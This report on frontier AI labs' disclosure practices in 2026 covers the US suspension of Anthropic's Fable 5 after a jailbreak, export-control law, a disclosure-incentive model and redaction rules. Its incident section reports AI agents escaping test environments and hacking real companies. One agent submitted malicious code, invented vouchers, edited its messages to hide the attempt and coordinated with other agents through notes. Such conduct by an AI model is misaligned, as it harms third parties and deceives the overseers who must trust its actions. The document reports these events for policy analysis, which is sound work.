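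Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak that got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstructed what happened next from interviews with people on several sides. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, but he also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

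On June 12, officials phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, an Anthropic source told Axios. The company kept them running while it argued its case. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

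The government did not publish the letter. Most people learned of it from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which complained that Lutnick had given no details of the security concern. The public's first detailed account of the finding therefore came from Anthropic, the company it had hurt. Bloomberg published the letter's text four days after the statement.

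### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws it revealed were minor and already known. After two weeks of review, the company reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried could reproduce the single exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, the security executive who later criticized the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Moussouris does not work for Anthropic, but the company had given her the report, and few other outsiders had read it.

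David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side on X. He wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused" (quoted in New Kerala, 2026). He also pointed out that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation, and doubted that a jailbreak of such a weapon could be minor. He added that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

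A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The two accounts are fairly close. Officials wanted the models down within 90 minutes, and Anthropic spent that time explaining why it saw no serious problem, which an official could easily hear as a refusal. The disagreement about severity is deeper, and Sacks's argument doesn't settle it. Mythos could be as dangerous as Anthropic had claimed even if this jailbreak unlocked almost none of that danger. But his argument shows that a lab's earlier warnings can affect how officials judge a later, smaller finding.

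Amazon's report was probably not the only cause of the restriction. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations that would receive Mythos and later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) also reported suspicions that a group linked to China had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the White House had not raised this in its talks about the jailbreak.

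Anthropic also maintained that it had the government's explicit approval to release Fable. If so, a lab can't count on prior approval to protect it from a finding that someone else makes after the launch.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a license for certain dealings. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department often sends such letters about shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls Lutnick's letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

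Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds cited in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That regulation is an odd basis for the rule, which applied equally to Canadian civilians.

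The greater legal difficulty is whether giving someone use of a model over the internet counts as an export. Under US rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in California has exported it to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, and never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a "considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology. The department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and Mayer Brown cites three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

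The government could reply that access does give away some of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on millions of Claude's answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts that this argument would succeed. Under export rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States isn't an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

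No court ruled on whether the restriction was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. As in the *Progressive* case, the government withdrew the restriction before a higher court could decide the question, so officials can threaten to use the same power again.

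Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the decision, and whether other models on sale had the same ability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He acknowledged that other agencies had not formally reviewed it but said they didn't have to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

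### The terms on which the models returned

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26, he allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and for its own foreign employees, but he kept Fable restricted. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, he withdrew the controls on both models, citing his department's evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong users (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable returned for users worldwide on July 1, after 19 days.

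By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment included the old safeguards, CAISI's testers apparently did not share Lutnick's alarm, but CAISI's own account is not public.

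Anthropic also announced that it would give government officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, lend them technical staff and computing power, and notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks. It would also share its threat intelligence reports, which describe how people misuse its models, with officials before publishing them. This last commitment matters most for what the public learns, because it gives officials time to object, though not a veto. Anthropic described some of these commitments as a continuation of earlier work, and neither side has published a document showing which, if any, were conditions for lifting the controls.

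Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily others could discover the technique. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. An agreed scale would have given the two sides a firmer basis for discussion in June. But if officials began restricting every model with a jailbreak above a certain score, labs would have a reason to avoid reporting such scores.

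### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a milder version of the same pressure. On June 26, it released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, all approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown officials the models in advance and that they had asked it to start with a limited release. It agreed because it thought this was the best route to a wide release within weeks, but wrote that such a process should not "become the long-term default". According to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, Sam Altman accepted the case for extensive testing but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

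CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions before releasing the model publicly on July 9. When a source described this as a green light from the administration, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). The official was legally correct, since Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing. But OpenAI had good reason to treat the officials' request as more than a suggestion, because Anthropic's models were offline at the time due to a letter from the Commerce Department.

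The request delayed public access to the model more than it delayed information about the model. OpenAI published a system card with the preview and said publicly that the government had asked for the limit, though it did not name the 20 companies.

### A simple model of the incentive

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) show that a seller may end up revealing everything it knows about its product, including the flaws, because buyers assume the worst about a seller who keeps quiet.

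To apply this to AI, suppose that each lab has one finding, whose severity x lies between 0 (harmless) and 1 (catastrophic), with every value equally likely. The lab can publish x or say nothing, but can't lie. Readers then estimate the finding's severity, and the lab suffers a loss equal to their estimate.

If every lab stayed silent, readers would assume each had the average finding, 0.5. Any lab with a finding below 0.5 would then do better to publish. Readers would know that the labs still silent were above 0.5, and would assume 0.75 for them. Labs between 0.5 and 0.75 would then publish, which would raise the estimate for the remaining silent labs to 0.875. This would continue until every lab had published.

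Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) explains one way this can fail. If some people have an innocent reason for silence and readers can't tell who they are, others can stay silent without revealing that they have something to hide. Suppose secrecy law bars a randomly chosen share q of the labs from publishing. The remaining labs, which are free to choose, will publish findings up to some threshold of severity t and withhold anything worse.

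A free lab with severity exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so readers must also estimate a silent lab's severity as t. That estimate is the average severity among silent labs, so the silent labs below t must balance those above it.

Below t, only the barred labs are silent. They make up a share qt of all labs and lie on average t/2 below the threshold, so their total distance from it is qt²/2. Above t, every lab is silent, whether barred or free. These labs make up a share 1 − t and lie on average (1 − t)/2 above the threshold, for a total of (1 − t)²/2. The two totals must be equal:

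(1 − t)² = qt²

Taking square roots gives 1 − t = t√q, and therefore t = 1/(1 + √q).

The share of labs that stay silent is (1 − t) + qt, which counts every lab above t and the barred labs below it. Since 1 − t = t√q, this share is t√q(1 + √q) = √q.

| Share of labs barred (q) | Free labs withhold findings above | Share of all labs silent (√q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none withheld | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 10% |
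| 0.04 | 0.83 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 50% |

A law that forces 4 percent of labs to stay silent therefore leaves 20 percent silent, four-fifths of them by choice. Even when few labs are required to keep secrets, the requirement can hide a larger number that are simply reluctant to disclose. Laws that let labs redact what they publish could have a similar effect if readers can't tell whether a redaction was required or merely convenient.

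### Adding a penalty for severe findings

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) adds a cost of publishing, such as when a company's figures help its competitors. The June directive suggests a loss that applies only to severe findings. Suppose the government bars no lab but imposes an extra loss c on any lab that publishes a finding whose severity s is above 0.8.

If every lab with a finding above 0.8 stays silent, readers will assume that a silent lab's finding is 0.9, the average of that range. A lab whose finding is barely above 0.8 would like to correct them, but publishing would mean losing 0.8 plus the penalty c. When c is just above 0.1, that is more than the 0.9 it loses by staying silent, so it doesn't publish. Labs with worse findings have even less to gain from publishing, so no finding above 0.8 is published. Labs with findings below 0.8 face no penalty and still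 publish.

Labs withhold fewer findings when the penalty is smaller. If the penalty c is 0.05, they publish findings up to 0.9, where publishing and silence both lead to a loss of 0.95, and withhold only those above 0.9.

In this version, readers still know that a silent lab has found something above 0.8, but they can't tell whether it is 0.81 or 0.99, which may be the distinction they most need. If the law also barred some other labs from reporting, a silent lab might have found nothing serious.

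### Buyers who want a dangerous model

Some readers prefer a high score. A bank's security team may want the model that is best at finding flaws, and an army may want the one that is best at exploiting them. If a lab gains, instead of losing, in proportion to the severity that readers infer, and there is no penalty, labs that are free to publish will disclose their most severe findings and withhold those below √q/(1 + √q), where q is the share of labs that the law bars from publishing. The threshold is 0.17 when the law bars 4 percent of labs and one third when it bars a quarter.

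Mild results then go unpublished, so the public record makes AI models look more dangerous than they are, even if every published statement is true. A real lab has both kinds of reader and can treat different findings differently. It might advertise a high hacking score to security customers while withholding evidence that the model sometimes disobeys, because hardly any customers want that trait.

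### Where the model falls short

Besides publishing a number or staying silent, labs can reframe a finding, describe it vaguely, or decide not to run a test whose result might hurt them. The last option is especially worrying because a penalty for findings can then reduce what labs know, as well as what they tell others.

The model also assumes that readers notice a missing result and draw the right conclusion. Many people never read a system card, and those who do can't always tell that a test is missing. A lab loses less by withholding a result if readers don't notice, so labs will withhold more than the formulas suggest. On the other hand, secrecy law mostly covers severe findings rather than a random sample, so readers should be more suspicious of a missing result than the model assumes, and labs that are free to publish have less cover for withholding results. Nobody has measured q,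 s or c for AI labs, so the percentages only illustrate how the incentives work.

The June case fits the model imperfectly because Anthropic did not publish the finding that led to the controls. Amazon made the finding and took it to the government. Anthropic could not have avoided the restriction by leaving something out of a system card, so other labs might have drawn a different lesson, such as fixing a reported jailbreak at once or limiting what partners may do with their results. Anthropic, however, encouraged outside testing by inviting security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable through HackerOne, a website for reporting flaws.

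### What labs published about hacking after June

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 two weeks after the directive, when an administration official had already told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government. OpenAI still wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software, while producing only about a third as much text. If labs strongly feared restrictions, they would probably have become quieter about severe hacking abilities.

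OpenAI volunteered that comparison, which was good advertising. Leaving it out would not have kept OpenAI from officials' notice, because they had already seen the model. In the same post, OpenAI stressed that the model had not crossed the "Critical" hacking threshold in its own safety framework. Sol had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but in those tests it had not produced a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI could therefore advertise the model's power to customers while presenting it to the government as manageable.

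Anthropic also kept a long chapter on hacking in its September system card. These publications are evidence against the model's strongest prediction, that labs publish no severe findings. A lab may still have withheld something worse, since outsiders see only what labs chose to publish.

Officials have also pressured labs not to withhold information from the government. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the executive order. A lab can avoid that threat by briefing officials privately, and the public may still learn nothing more.

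### The argument that unreleased models escape scrutiny

The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* argues that the government's measures miss the most capable models, which labs have finished training but not announced. The institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that in early 2026 these models were about two months ahead of anything public. Lutnick's letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so a foreign employee who lost access to them could lawfully have used a stronger successor. The executive order doesn't clearly provide for testing models that a lab has no plans to release. A company such as Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, could escape government scrutiny entirely.

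The institute proposes three remedies. Officials could interpret the voluntary framework to include unreleased models, the president could require labs to hand them over, or labs could report regularly on what their best internal models can do. Under each remedy, a lab would have to notify the government whenever a new model matched or beat its previous best on the government's classified tests.

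The gap exists, and restricting only released models probably widens it, because a lab that fears restrictions can keep a model for its own use and still benefit from it. But all three remedies would inform the government and not the public. The institute worries that China will steal these models, that employees will misuse them, and that American agencies will lack the best tools. It doesn't discuss the danger that a lab will lose control of its own model, which that summer's disclosures revealed.

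A lab will sometimes reveal an unreleased model voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Model 2 in August. Its risk report, quoted by Mowshowitz, described the model as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's staff already used it heavily, and that an unreleased model had carried out one of the break-ins the company had disclosed earlier. The institute mentions reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June. If that was Model 2, the public learned of it about seven weeks later, and government testers might reasonably want to know sooner.

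### AI models that attacked real targets

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. On July 30, Anthropic reported that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during security tests, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

On August 4, UK AISI published its account of the 19 unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It had given seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network and run it 122 times. On July 28, its security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within an hour. UK AISI's *Incident Report* traces the actions to 10 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for the code. When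 someone publicly challenged it, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The agent also left notes offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the notes.

The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. UK AISI acknowledged that in some runs its own faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise legitimately, and that nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet. It also could not establish when the agent realized its targets were real. This weakens the evidence that the model knowingly deceived people, though the maintainer would have suffered the same harm either way.

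The same day, OpenAI (2026) described the two actions by its own model in the British tests, along with a separate incident at Irregular, a company that tests models for it. Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The fictional company they were supposed to attack happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real site.

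Ten days later, Anthropic cited the recent security incidents when it raised its misalignment rating in the August risk report, according to Axios. In April, it had judged the risk from Mythos Preview to be very low but higher than for its previous models. In the August report, Anthropic also admitted mistakes, including running agents with access to sensitive resources without restrictions or monitoring, and directly training a model on misaligned behavior during a production run. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that the new rating rested on incomplete evidence, because Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's behavior in the British tests.

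### The European response

These disclosures soon drew the attention of the European Commission, which was in talks with both companies by July 31, two days before it gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against them. In October, its AI Office sent them formal requests for information, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the first test of those rules. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report.

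Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Legal experts doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and the break-ins happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the companies might still have failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research.

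### Why the labs were open

Law explains at most part of this openness. European enforcement began on August 2, after both labs had disclosed their July break-ins, and Euronews reported that the labs gave documents to the AI Office voluntarily. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned article, quotes a Commission official as saying that both labs informed the Commission before going public. If the quotation is accurate, the rules may have prompted those private notices, but they would not explain why the labs also made the break-ins public. American securities law may also have mattered. Both companies had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and a company that hides a serious known problem from investors risks being sued later.

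The likelihood that someone else would reveal the incidents better explains most of the disclosures. Hugging Face and the three companies Claude had hacked could have discovered the break-ins themselves. Irregular had told other labs about related incidents, and Anthropic had already disclosed a similar configuration error. OpenAI had almost no choice in the British case, because UK AISI told it about the incident on August 3 and published the next day. UK AISI had to notify GitHub and the people its agents had contacted, any of whom could have made the incident public.

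The disclosure model can include the chance that a hidden finding comes out anyway. Suppose that chance is one half, and that a lab caught hiding a finding loses k on top of the finding's severity and the penalty c. By the same steps as before, every lab publishes again once k is at least c. If exposure is less likely, k has to be larger. Victims and outside testers therefore make publishing the safer choice, but only for incidents that leave traces outside the lab.

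Anthropic's new risk rating and its account of Model 2 left few such traces. Anthropic's policy required a regular risk report covering some internal models, and METR's reviewers saw the internal version, so a much softer public version would have been awkward. But Anthropic wrote that policy and could have described both the rating and Model 2 more vaguely. Reputation seems the most likely reason for the disclosures. The company presents itself as unusually careful about safety, and customers, employees and regulators may trust it more if it admits to problems.

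None of these findings was the kind the Commerce Department had punished in June. Lutnick acted because foreigners might obtain a hacking tool, and the US government has not restricted a model for disobeying its testers. Labs could therefore be open about misalignment that summer without expecting another letter from him. If Europe opened a formal investigation, companies would be penalized for misalignment findings too, partly because they had come forward. The Commission could limit the damage by announcing much heavier fines for concealed incidents than for those labs report promptly.

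## What labs leave out of system cards and risk reports

California, New York and the European Union have each set rules on what frontier labs must publish about catastrophic risks, and all three let labs leave some information out. The rules differ in how they treat national security and in who, if anyone, can see what was left out.

### The American redaction clauses

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires a lab to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, which the law defines as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A system card can serve as the report. Labs with yearly revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

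The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

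A lab may redact whatever is "necessary" to protect US national security, public safety, its trade secrets or its own cybersecurity, or to obey other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so it can keep the explanation vague if it thinks a fuller one would reveal a secret. The lab makes these decisions itself. It must keep the full text for five years, presumably so that an investigator could ask for it, but the clause doesn't require the lab to send that text to anyone.

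New York nearly gave officials a routine way to check what labs leave out. The version of its RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 required labs to give the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to unredacted safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also required a yearly independent audit. But lawmakers then replaced much of the text with California's, under changes they had negotiated with the governor, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

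The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has almost the same redaction clause as SB 53 and leaves the unredacted text with the lab. The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. California's limit is $1 million per violation. These fines are small compared with the revenue Anthropic feared losing in its dispute with the Pentagon.

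California officials learn some things that the public doesn't. Large labs must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. The definition of an incident is also narrow. For instance, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, so the break-ins that labs disclosed in July 2026 probably didn't qualify.

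Under SB 53, labs also may not stop certain employees from telling the attorney general about a violation, so an employee who knew a redaction was unjustified could report it. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's act has no such protection.

### In Europe, the regulator gets the longer version

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for the makers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The rules took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

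The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in full on the Future of Life Institute's page for it, requires a lab that signs to publish a summary of its report on each model, but only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The lab can remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken its safety or security measures. The chapter doesn't list national security as a separate reason to shorten the public summary, and it doesn't require the lab to explain what it removed.

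The Commission's AI Office gets much more. The lab must give it all the test results that bear on the risks, explain how it ran and scored each test, and compare the scores with human performance where possible. It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The lab may redact the AI Office's copy only where redactions "are required by national security laws to which Signatories are subject".

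Suppose an American lab finds that its model can work out an unpublished detail of a nuclear weapon, and the US government considers that detail Restricted Data. The lab could leave the finding out of its public report in California and say little about why. It would also have to cut the detail from the copy it sends to the AI Office, although the office would still see a trade secret that the lab had cut from the public report.

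| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What large labs publish | Summaries of risk assessments and results | The same | A summary of the model report, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Is national security a ground for public cuts? | Yes | Yes | Not by name |
| Must the lab explain public cuts? | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | No |
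| Who has the full text? | The lab, for five years | The lab, for five years | The lab and the AI Office, except for what national security law requires the lab to cut |

The code's list of what the AI Office receives is also a useful standard for judging a public system card. Most of it would be safe to publish. For a biology test, the number of questions, the scoring method and human experts' scores let readers interpret the result without giving them the means to make a weapon. The sample answers are the dangerous part, and a lab could give those only to the regulator.

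### Leaving something out without redacting it

The American laws require labs to explain redactions, but a lab can avoid redacting anything by writing a short summary. Suppose a model correctly answers 150 of 200 questions about nuclear weapons. If the lab puts that score in its report and then redacts it, it must describe and justify the redaction. If it writes only that it tested the model's knowledge of nuclear weapons and found the risk acceptable, it has no redaction to explain. Both laws limit this somewhat by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

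Some models are exempt from these duties. A model trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations doesn't need a transparency report, however dangerous it is. SB 53 also doesn't count giving a model to someone mainly for testing as a release, so a lab can give an unreleased model to CAISI without publishing anything.

SB 53 is less clear about models made for the military. It defines a release to include making a model available to any third party, which could cover a substantially modified version built for the Pentagon. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government", so a lab might have to publish a report on such a model but could leave out the risks of the Pentagon's lawful uses of it.

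### How Anthropic redacts its risk reports

Anthropic began with a pilot report, finished in October 2025, on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would take harmful actions on its own. It cut some text from the public version but gave METR the full report (Anthropic, 2025).

In its 2026 reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the same two grounds for redaction, misuse and commercial sensitivity. It said it cut commercial information only where the public benefit of publishing didn't justify revealing it. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic said it cut text that would "directly increase misuse-related risk", but it dropped the word "directly" in the Mythos Preview report. This may have been a routine edit, but the later wording, read literally, allows more cuts, such as removing a test method that would help an attacker only in combination with other information.

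Neither of these statements mentions national security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions it under the broad heading of legal compliance. The rule requiring Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public risk report is new, according to a news item on Webull. The company had already marked some earlier redactions, including the redacted appendix in the February 2026 risk report.

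The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, its responsible scaling officer, its board or its trust can make that judgment. The trust can also request a review of any report.

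An outside reviewer must publish an opinion on whether the stated reasons for the redactions are sound, whether the redactions fairly balance the company's interests against the public's, and whether they hide anything relevant to the reviewer's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic should cut from the reviewer's copy only what it must to obey legal prohibitions or protect its legal rights. A reviewer can therefore read passages that Anthropic withheld from the public because they would help competitors, but might never see passages covered by secrecy law. The European AI Office is in much the same position. Findings that are secret by law may be rare, but they are the hardest for outsiders to check.

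According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), its staff saw the redacted passages of Anthropic's February report and a draft of the company's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. The questions may have been as valuable as the redacted text, since a report can also omit things the lab never wrote down. METR published its original and updated reviews together, with an appendix on how they differed, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to reflect changes that the second review had anticipated.

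### What the August report added

One of the most serious omissions from the February report, and one that did not come from redaction, was a lapse in Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with such weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

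Anthropic disclosed all this in its August report, where it admitted that the February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. It also retroactively raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". An outside reviewer who had read every redacted passage of the February report could still have missed the problem, because the report didn't cover it.

The company then had Claude Sonnet 5 search for harmful biological content in everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This result is fairly reassuring, but it depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognized dangerous requests. Anthropic concluded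 that there were now more likely to be other problems of this kind that it didn't know about.

The same report left out an entire incident. Anthropic had given a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the draft for misleading statements, omissions and excessive redactions. In its review, which Anthropic published, the model called the section it examined candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms. One was that Anthropic had redacted one of the most informative incidents about whether its models were aligned. The model wrote that "the public record is poorer for its absence" and that the company could have published an abstract version.

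Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, addressing the other two in more detail would have been worthwhile. This is unusually direct evidence that haste can leave gaps in these documents. The Next Web does not report why the company cut the incident. National security is one possible reason, but the scaling policy also mentions protecting details about training methods and the organizations Anthropic works with.

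The reviewer was an AI model, which had a conflict of interest in assessing a report on whether AI models can be trusted. This conflict was disclosed at the start of the review, which took only 24 minutes. But Anthropic published the criticism of the redacted incident even though it was against the company's interest, so readers at least know that something is missing. Anthropic's trust had not requested an outside review of the August report, which both The Next Web and Mowshowitz criticized, though METR did review the report's section on misalignment.

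### Biology, hacking and nuclear weapons in the system cards

Anthropic (2026) published the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, days before the government restricted both models. The company treated the model as able to help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons. It concluded that the model fell short of the next threshold, which covers novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

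Anthropic also warned in the card that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the model's weights. It added that it didn't think such states were prioritizing an attempt. The warning suggests that Anthropic doesn't avoid national-security subjects in public.

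The card's executive summary also discloses a fair amount about hacking. It places Mythos 5 far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and modestly ahead of Mythos Preview at skills such as writing exploits, and it mentions that internal and outside testers tried to break the safeguards. But it doesn't mention nuclear weapons or explain the omission.

Several explanations are possible, and a reader of the summary can't tell which is right. The most useful nuclear results may be secret by law, as they were when the National Nuclear Security Administration tested earlier Claude models. The current version of Anthropic's scaling policy also has no nuclear threshold, and the company may have stopped treating the subject as a priority. SB 53 counts help with nuclear weapons as a catastrophic risk, but Anthropic says in its policy that it handles such legal definitions in separate compliance documents.

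In the same card, Anthropic gives a general reason for thin coverage that is unrelated to secrecy. If a model has passed a danger threshold and the company already has the required safeguards, it may write less about whether the model really passed. That saves work, but readers may learn less about a model's abilities just as those abilities become dangerous. The later card for Mythos 5.1 did include detailed biology scores and an average for human experts, though Anthropic already treated the model as having crossed the first threshold.

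Changing a threshold can also make a finding easier to miss. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons once covered models that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, according to The Next Web. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In the August report, Anthropic said its models might significantly help such people but did not meet the new definition. Someone who checks only whether a model crossed the threshold will miss that it might give significant help.

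### How the cards compare with those of rivals

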